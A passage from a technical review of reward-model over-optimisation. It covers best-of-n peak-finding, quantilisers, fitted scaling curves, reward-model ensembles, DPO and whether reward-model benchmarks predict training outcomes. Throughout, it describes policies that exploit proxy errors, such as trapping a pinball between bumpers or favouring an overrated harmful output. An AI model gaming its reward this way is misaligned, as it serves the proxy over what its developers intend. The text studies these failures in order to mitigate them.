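With proxy E, the optimiser reaches its final corner after moving 1.04 units, and further optimisation changes nothing. Steepest ascent in any finite environment also stops after a finite distance, because its path consists of finitely many straight stretches and ends at a policy that maximises the proxy. For a small enough problem, an ordinary computer can find that policy exactly. The ordering of proxies in the limit is then also their ordering at the optimisation strength actually used, so the objection that real systems never come near the limit doesn't apply. It still applies to best-of-n with a language model, which may never draw the highest-scoring text.

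### Finding the peak for best-of-n

A developer using best-of-n can try to find the peak of true reward directly. Khalaf and colleagues replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's outputs. If r(u) is the average true reward of outputs at percentile u, the average true reward under best-of-n is the average of r(u) weighted by n × uⁿ⁻¹. As n increases, the weight shifts towards the highest percentiles.

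In one of their examples, r(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), so true reward rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. With r(u) scaled to a maximum of 1, the average true reward from best-of-n is 0.19 for n = 1, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, 0.27 for n = 100 and 0.03 for n = 1,000.

The claim that such a curve has at most one turning point is based on the paper's single-crossing theorem. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, under both best-of-n and "best-of-Poisson", which draws a random number of samples, but it is false in this generality. Suppose the true reward r(u) is 1 between the 40th and 80th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then gives an expected true reward of 0.40 for n = 1, 0.48 for n = 2, 0.03 for n = 20 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to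 one that changes with n.

A weaker version holds for best-of-n. The curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than r(u), so if true reward rises and then falls once along the proxy's ranking, the curve has at most one peak. Moving from one sample to two raises true reward exactly when true reward is positively correlated with the percentile, while only the top percentiles matter when n is large. Without some knowledge of r(u), a developer who sees true reward fall as n goes from 8 to 64 can't tell whether it would recover at larger n.

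To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer collects outputs that have both a proxy score and an independent measurement of true reward, perhaps from a stronger model acting as judge or a reward model too expensive to run on every sample. The developer converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which the slope of the curve is zero:

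average of r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ = 0

This needs to happen only once, and nobody has to know the proxy's largest error in advance. But the scored outputs must include enough of the outputs that the proxy ranks highest. In the four-output example, 1,000 outputs from the reference policy have a 37% chance of not including the harmful one. If it is missing, proxy C appears to improve with every extra sample.

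A developer who can find the peaks can also compare the proxies at their best settings. C peaks at 0.81 with 46 samples and D at 0.42 with 14, so C is the better choice even though D does better in the limit.

Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods with small reward models as proxies, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. For some proxies they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in true reward was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. For some proxies true reward fell from the start, so the best n was 1. For others it fell or stayed level before rising at large n.

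They also tried "soft best-of-n", which picks among the n outputs at random but favours higher scores, with an adjustable setting for how strongly. In a test with 60,000 summaries of one post, they made the proxy wrong only about the top 5%. With around 50 samples or more, the best setting then yielded about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which limits optimisation without requiring knowledge of where the proxy goes wrong. It ranks a reference policy's possible outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a reference policy that weights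 actions by how likely a human is to take them.

Picking from the top fraction q multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/q. If every output y has a cost of at least zero, then

expected cost = sum of (new probability of y) × cost(y)
≤ sum of (reference probability of y / q) × cost(y)
= (1/q) × (expected cost under the reference policy)

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times the reference policy's. If the reference policy produces a harmful output once in 100,000 tries, the quantiliser does so at most once in 1,000.

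Best-of-100 has the same bound, because it can only select an output that is among the 100 draws. But the quantiliser's outputs average the 99.5th percentile on the proxy, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other method with the same cap on cost scores better on the proxy. Despite having the same cap, the quantiliser moves the model further from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence.

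The proof doesn't use the proxy's scores, so the bound is the same for every proxy and can't rank them. In the four-output example with q = 0.01, it limits the chance of the harmful output to 10% for both C and D. C reaches this limit and D never produces the harmful output, yet C yields more true reward, 0.70 compared with 0.40. With q = 0.001, C always picks the harmful output and yields −2, while D still yields 0.40. The quantiliser gets equal true reward from C and D at q = 0.005, but the cost bound doesn't identify this crossover.

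To set q, then, a developer needs to know the expected cost of the reference policy and how much cost is tolerable.

### When the cost bound is too weak

A hundredfold increase in the chance of disaster may be far too much. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in 1,000 tries, the bound for q = 0.01 allows one once in 10. The same limit applies to good outputs, so if only one reference output in a million solves a problem, the quantiliser finds a solution at most once in 10,000 tries.

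Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Suppose a harmful plan requires three particular actions, each of which the reference policy takes with probability 1 in 1,000, so that it completes the plan once in a billion attempts. If the agent quantilises each choice separately with q = 0.01, each action can become 100 times as likely, and the whole plan a million times as likely. Quantilising once over complete plans limits the factor to 100, but requires a trustworthy distribution over complete plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

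A limit on cost also doesn't guarantee high true reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result for a proxy that never underrates anything. If the proxy overrates the reference policy's outputs by k on average, then

expected true reward ≥ (expected proxy reward of the quantiliser) − k/q

With scores between 0 and 1, q = 0.01 and k = 0.02, this guarantees only that true reward is at least −1. If k is instead 0.001, the quantiliser's true reward is at most 0.1 below its proxy reward. The guarantee disappears as q approaches zero, which fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that selecting above a rising threshold achieves nothing when independent error is heavy-tailed.

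If the proxy can underrate outputs by up to c, the guarantee weakens by c × (1 − q)/q, or 99c for q = 0.01. Carey proves that if the proxy can both underrate and overrate outputs without limit, only imitating the reference policy has any guarantee. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantiliser in between.

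Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks by training agents to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, the driver was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

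Agents trained to maximise these proxies scored well on them but had low true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was substantially better in Hopper, but quantilisers were somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In those two tasks, a flat score, which amounts to plain imitation, would have been a better choice than the proxy used, even for a quantiliser. Only Video Pinball satisfied the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Carey points out that the agents had only samples of human behaviour and imitated them imperfectly, so the guarantee for an ideal quantiliser may not carry over.

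## Experiments that measure true reward as optimisation increases

Theorists can easily construct pairs of proxies whose ranking by true reward reverses as optimisation increases. To find out whether this happens with real reward models, experimenters have to measure the true reward that each one yields at many optimisation strengths, which is too expensive to do with human judges. Gao and colleagues made such measurements affordable by using a "gold" reward model in place of the judges.

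### A reward model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. The experimenters used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

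The main weakness of this design is that the "true" reward is the output of a model. The gold model and the proxies all belong to the GPT-3 family, so they may share flaws. For example, if the gold model and a proxy both score confident-sounding answers too highly, optimisation could make answers worse by human standards while the gold score goes up. The gold model may also be least reliable on the unusual answers that strong optimisation produces. Since the largest proxies resemble it most, part of their advantage could come from sharing its mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

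One of their examples shows such a gap. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 picks "A sponge", which is right and has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picks a description of a tornado, which scores −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picks an answer about potholes, which scores 0.55, higher than the right answer. Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

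### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and are fitted separately for each method and proxy. A larger α means that true reward rises faster at first, and a larger β means that the curve bends down more strongly. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the peak score.) Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

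They link each coefficient to a different kind of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. A fixed share of every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true reward, and the rest comes from selecting answers whose noise happens to be high. This kind of error lowers α but never makes true reward fall. They attribute the fall in true reward mostly to the reward model's mistakes on answers unlike its training data, which β captures.

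The same pattern appears without a gold model. In the course that accompanies the RLHF Book, Lambert describes it as a recurring one in RLHF runs, where training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluation scores peak and then decline.

KL divergence is a poor common scale for the two methods, so Gao and colleagues also plotted gold score against proxy score, which makes the methods look more alike. On this plot, best-of-n has the higher gold score at first, but reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak. The ranking of two optimisation methods by gold score can therefore change even when the proxy stays the same.

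### Where two best-of-n curves cross

Suppose two proxies have coefficients α₁, β₁ and α₂, β₂. Under best-of-n, the difference between their true rewards is

d × [ (α₁ − α₂) − (β₁ − β₂) × d ]

When d is small, the first bracket dominates and the proxy with the larger α is ahead. When d is large, the proxy with the smaller β is ahead. If the same proxy has both advantages, it leads at every strength. Otherwise the curves cross at

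d = (α₁ − α₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

For example, let proxy G have α = 1.0 and β = 0.25, and let proxy H have α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. Their curves cross at d = 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats.

| d | KL divergence in nats | Samples (n) | True reward under G | True reward under H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.80 |

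G is the better choice for a developer who draws 16 samples, and H is better for one who draws 1,000. On the interpretation of α and β above, G is the more accurate proxy on ordinary answers and H is the more robust one on unusual answers. A developer who could stop optimising each proxy when true reward peaks would get a true reward of 1.00 from G and 1.07 from H.

The formula is very sensitive to errors in the coefficients because it divides one small difference by another. The crossover comes at about 43 samples if G's β is 0.27 instead of 0.25, and at about 1,400 if it is 0.23. An 8% error in one coefficient can therefore move the crossover by a factor of more than five. Two fitted curves may show that a crossover exists, but not whether a system that draws 200 samples is past it.

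### Whether larger reward models lead throughout

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for reward models of every size, and that β fell as size increased. Oddly, with a common α, the formula implies that all the curves meet at d = 1, or 1 nat, where true reward equals α. Larger reward models give higher true reward beyond that point and lower true reward before it.

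This crossover is probably an artefact of the formula, which has an infinite slope at d = 0. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that the formula likely doesn't hold near there. The paper also tested formulas with a finite slope, but these predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra coefficient. So the fits support ranking larger reward models first above about 1 nat, but are unreliable below it.

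For best-of-n, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the coefficients α and β but doesn't tabulate them, so we can't check exactly whether larger reward models give higher gold scores at every optimisation strength. The paper says that β falls smoothly as reward models get larger, but doesn't say whether α rises or falls, only that it changes smoothly. If α rises or stays level, larger reward models do better at every strength. A smaller one could overtake a larger one at some strengths only if α falls with size. The paper mentions no such crossover and reports that larger reward models gave better gold scores overall.

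More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. The extra comparisons had to be new. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement, while going through 8,000 once gave a clear one.

In these experiments, the ordering by reward-model size seems to be the same at moderate optimisation strengths as at the highest strengths measured. That may be because the proxies all learned from the same labels and differed mainly in how well they learned, much as the proxies of Karwowski and colleagues differed only in how much weight they gave the true reward. Nobody in this experiment compared a proxy like G with one like H.

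The size of the language model under optimisation mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is evidence against the worry that a more capable model finds a proxy's errors sooner, but it is weak because the experiment tested only two model sizes, both small by current standards.

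### Penalties and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also trained with KL penalties of various weights, using a 1.2-billion-parameter reward model. At any given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore helped only in the way early stopping does. That benefit can still be large, as it was in the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues.

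If this holds for other reward models, a KL penalty cannot change which of two proxies yields more true reward at a given divergence. It changes only the divergence at which each run ends, and the same penalty weight may end their runs at different divergences. However, the experimenters thought the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also keeps each update close to the recent policy. This slows drift from the reference policy, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

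Collecting fresh labels should change the curve itself. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the current policy's outputs before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term is proportional to β, so a proxy that over-optimises badly gains most from retraining. Under this formula, k stages would move the crossover between two proxies k times further out in d and k² times further out in KL divergence, so three stages would move a crossover from 10 nats to 90. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

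### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and his co-authors found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues studied this dependence in September 2026, with a theory and a larger experiment.

Their theory starts from a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of answers, without knowing their rewards or the prompt, and learns which answer in each pair is better. A policy then uses this information to pick a relevant answer, while staying within a KL divergence of K from a reference policy that ignores reward. However the policy uses the data, its average gain in true reward is at most

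σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K arises because moving K nats away from a policy can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

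Even that is optimistic, because a policy that has seen each answer in only one comparison can't tell which is best overall. Aouad and colleagues show that a similar gain is achievable by comparing every pair within a smaller set of answers. About 5,000 comparisons, for example, are enough to rank 100 answers completely. When K is large enough, this method gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(p√(2M))), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M is very large. Noisy labels change the constants in this result but not its form.

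If p = 0.01, a proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons and one trained on 1 million have the following upper limits on their gains, in units of σ.

| KL budget in nats | 1,000 comparisons | 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 2.47 | 3.46 |
| 9 | 2.47 | 4.24 |
| 12 | 2.47 | 4.45 |

The smaller dataset supports a budget of about 3 nats and the larger one about 10. Below 3 nats, K sets the same limit for both proxies, so the theory does not distinguish between them. Above 3 nats, only the proxy with more data can keep improving. A developer who tested both at 3 nats might see no benefit from the extra 999,000 comparisons, choose the proxy with less data, and lose up to 1.8σ after raising the budget to 9 nats. A tie under weak optimisation is therefore poor evidence that two proxies will stay level under stronger optimisation, although in this example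 the proxy with more data never falls behind.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in proportion to log(pM). Ten times as much data then justifies 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. They add that exceeding the budget risks over-optimisation, but their theorems don't show true reward falling. The proxy in their proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder can never lower expected true reward, because the proxy already discounts answers the data provide no information about. Real reward models give high scores to some unfamiliar answers, so optimising them harder can lower true reward.

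### A test with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and came from a different family, Qwen3. This makes them less likely to share flaws with the gold model, though they still could.

The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of real conversations. They grouped the answers into 300 pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192.

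This peak rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). With clean labels, R² (the share of the variation that a formula explains) was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy it was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for a formula based on √M and 0.57 for one based on M. The fitted curve flattens slowly. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons accounts for 41% of the total rise, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 accounts for 33%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, R² was still about 0.95 or 0.96.

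The results rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy a formula based on log M fits about as well as one based on √(log M), and slightly better with noisy labels. The fits test the theory's prediction of how the height of the peak grows with M, but not its prediction that the best KL budget grows like log M, which a developer would use to decide when to stop.

The good fit also supports the formula more than its derivation. The derivation assumes that rewards are independent, so comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. But every test answer in the experiment was new, and all of the gain came from the proxy's ability to generalise. Gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. In the four prompts examined, low scores were more common than expected.

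The experimenters approximated the optimal policy under a KL penalty by giving more weight to the higher-scoring of the 8,192 samples, and did not train any model by reinforcement learning against these proxies. A policy restricted to these samples can have a KL divergence of at most log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from choosing among them uniformly.

### Ensembles of reward models

In an earlier paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining reward models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most proxies had 44 million. In some runs the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree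 at about that rate.

With some labels flipped and the best of 12,500 answers selected, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. On individual prompts, the ensembles' answers beat the single models' only about 58% of the time. When labels were noisy, optimising the ensemble's average score still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious methods avoided it.

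Coste and colleagues do not report a crossover between ensembles and single reward models. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the advantage of ensembles was clearer after longer training, when KL divergence was higher. This resembles the table for two dataset sizes, where the better proxy's advantage grows as optimisation gets stronger.

The five 44-million-parameter models behaved differently despite having the same data and settings. The one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while others with lower error did. If seeds alone can make that much difference, a comparison of two proxies that uses one trained copy of each may reflect the seeds rather than the proxies.

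With clean labels, over-optimisation was hard to see within 12,500 samples. It was easier to produce under reinforcement learning. A single reward model trained on noisy labels required a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and that penalty significantly reduced performance, whereas the cautious ensembles required a weight of only 0.01.

For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues estimate KL divergence as the average of half the squared log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is accurate only when the policies are close. If they applied the formula to whole answers, an estimate of 150 nats would correspond to a true divergence of at most 17 nats. A crossover point measured in nats in one paper may therefore not apply in another.

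### Training without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, the proxy is implicit in the language model, which in effect scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods by training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Their stand-in for true reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

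Performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Many runs with loose KL constraints performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. Because the same network is both the proxy and the policy here, this effect of model size is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are less prone to over-optimisation.

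Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons of the first two. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, DPO assigns the same loss to every policy that also does so, including one that produces the third answer 98% of the time. The data contain no comparisons involving the third answer, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

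The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well. The two formulas can imply very different crossover points. With the coefficients of proxies G and H, the crossover is at 4 nats under the best-of-n formula and at about 55 nats under the reinforcement-learning formula.

One comparison in the paper may involve a crossover. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with an extra correction against long answers did worse than the standard version in the "lower KL constraint region", which presumably means at small divergences. The correction did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues note that the two versions behaved differently depending on the KL budget, but do not identify a point where one overtakes the other. With only 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard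 error of about 3 percentage points, so a small lead in either direction could be noise.

### Beyond the measured range

Fitted curves have had one success at extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and its predictions held up when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Going much further by the same method is impractical. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At that rate, reaching 16 nats, the last row of the table for proxies G and H, would take about 1.4 million hours. To find out whether G falls to zero there, a developer would have to rely on the formula or use another optimisation method, with different coefficients.

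The formula also contains no information about answers too rare to appear in the data. Even 60,000 samples would almost certainly miss a disastrous answer that has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled, so the measured curve would look the same with or without it.

Long runs without a decline have the same limitation. Coste and colleagues extended reinforcement learning with ensembles from 3,000 steps to 10,000, saw stable gold scores, and suggested that performance would stay close to optimal however far optimisation went. But taking the lowest of five scores protects against an error only if at least one reward model does not share it. The five models had the same architecture, pretraining and comparisons, so all five probably share some errors, and 10,000 steps may have been too few for the policy to find them.

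The fitted curves also cannot show how the proxies rank in the limit. In both formulas, true reward eventually falls without bound, and under best-of-n the proxy with the smaller β eventually gives the higher true reward. But a language model can write only finitely many answers, so its gold scores have a minimum and the formulas must eventually fail. The actual limit depends on the gold score of the answer each proxy ranks highest for each prompt, and a fit to 60,000 samples cannot determine that score.

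## Whether scores given to reward models in advance predict training results

A developer choosing between reward models usually can't train a language model against each one, so most developers compare benchmark scores instead. The usual score is accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Random scoring would get 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by mostly asking the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench, the most widely used earlier benchmark.

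### What accuracy leaves out

A proxy's accuracy depends on which pairs of outputs are in the test. Consider proxies C and D from the four-output example, where C overrates a rare harmful output and D mixes up the acceptable output and the good one. If we draw pairs from the reference policy and ignore pairs of identical outputs, C's accuracy is 99.4% and D's is 95.6%. If the test instead contains each of the six possible pairs once, C scores 50% and D scores 83%. The first test ranks the two proxies correctly for best-of-n with 2 to 223 samples, and the second ranks them correctly in the limit.

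A benchmark of ordinary answers barely tests how a reward model scores rare ones, even though training could later make them common. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores, which matters under a KL penalty.

### Equally accurate reward models with different results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model was used in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. They optimised the same Llama model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured success as the gain in true reward divided by the gain from optimising the true reward directly with the same settings.

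| Agreement between accuracy and success | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall (rank) correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

If ties are rare, these Kendall correlations mean that accuracy ordered about 83% of comparisons correctly for best-of-n and 73% for PPO. The last row would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always led to the best policy, and about 0.31 if developers chose among the nine at random. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for these figures. But they also found that proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results, and developers often have to choose between such proxies.

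The most useful test pairs differed by optimisation method. Accuracy best predicted success for best-of-n when the better answer in each pair was of middling quality and the worse one was poor, and for PPO when the better answer was near the top and the worse one was middling. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimising more strongly, which moves the policy's answers up the ranking, so the proxy has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A test for strong optimisation should therefore contain answers like those a strongly optimised policy would produce. Drawing the test answers from the unoptimised Llama model didn't reliably help.

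### Accuracy and training speed

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that reward variance also matters for policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO. Reward variance is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the current policy's answers to a prompt. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, training barely favours any of them over the others.

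Suppose a policy gives a good answer (true reward 1) and a mediocre answer (0.5) about equally often, and very rarely gives a terrible answer (0). Proxy P scores the three answers 1, 0.99 and 0, which ranks them correctly. Proxy Q scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks one of the three pairs in the wrong order. In the simplest kind of policy, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, training moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one at a rate proportional to the difference in their scores. Training with P therefore takes 100 times as long as training with Q to bring the good answer to the same frequency. Both proxies' scores already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling them to a common range wouldn't change this.

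Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that training can be fast even when the reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores a good answer much higher than everything else. Under best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

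Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the squeezed version and the true reward.

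| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

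True reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate proxies. After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the experimenters designed to be accurate but to raise true reward slowly. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the rise in true reward.

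In the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner, and true reward could start to fall. The true reward is the best possible objective under unlimited optimisation, so a developer who chose on that basis would pick it over every proxy. With little training, that choice would produce a worse model than the faster proxy would.

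### One policy and one budget

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose two proxies each give a high score to only one answer, and these answers are different but both good. A policy that often produces the first proxy's answer but almost never the second's will learn quickly from the first proxy and hardly at all from the second. If those frequencies are swapped, the policy will learn faster from the second proxy. Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even when the two policies start with the same expected true reward.

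They found the same thing in practice with several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families and four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model led to the highest true reward depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

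A ranking of proxies at a given optimisation strength therefore holds only for a particular reference policy and budget. A proxy that produces higher true reward than another after a fixed number of training steps may produce lower true reward at a fixed KL divergence, because the more accurate reward models typically moved the policy a smaller KL distance to reach the same true reward. Low variance in a proxy's rewards can also delay harm, because the policy learns more slowly and so takes longer to start exploiting the proxy's errors.

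### Errors on rare answers in a short run

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward errors matter during policy-gradient training, and finds that some help. In the example above, Q underrates the mediocre answer. This doubles its gap with the good answer, so the policy learns twice as fast from Q as from the true reward.

They also prove that for any fixed training time T, errors on sufficiently rare answers hardly matter. Suppose proxy and true reward differ only on some set of answers, and by at most Δ. The policy trained on the proxy then stays within a distance ε of the policy trained on the true reward, if the initial probability of the set is at most

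2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

The distance is the total amount of probability that differs between the policies, B is the length of the longest vector describing an answer, and T is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the set's probability must be below about one in a million for T = 1, and below 4 in 100 billion for T = 2. The condition gets stricter so quickly as T grows because it accounts for answers that resemble one another. For example, if training rewards slightly longer answers, it can also raise the probability of extremely long ones that the policy almost never produced before.

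This result is compatible with the earlier example in which an output with a probability of one in a million took over the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because that example concerned the optimum, whereas Shang and colleagues study how far training gets in a limited time. Their proof assumes a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients, so it doesn't give a safe number of steps for a real language model.

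Versions of accuracy based on the theory account for how harmful each ranking mistake is likely to be during training. They usually correlated better with a language model's performance after RLHF than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

### Benchmarks checked against training

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both optimisation methods. For best-of-16, they tested 113 reward models on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average performance. They then used PPO with 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Five of the 17 appear below.

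| Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, another training run | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, with flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best result under best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with it barely improved on the policy's initial score of 54.1.

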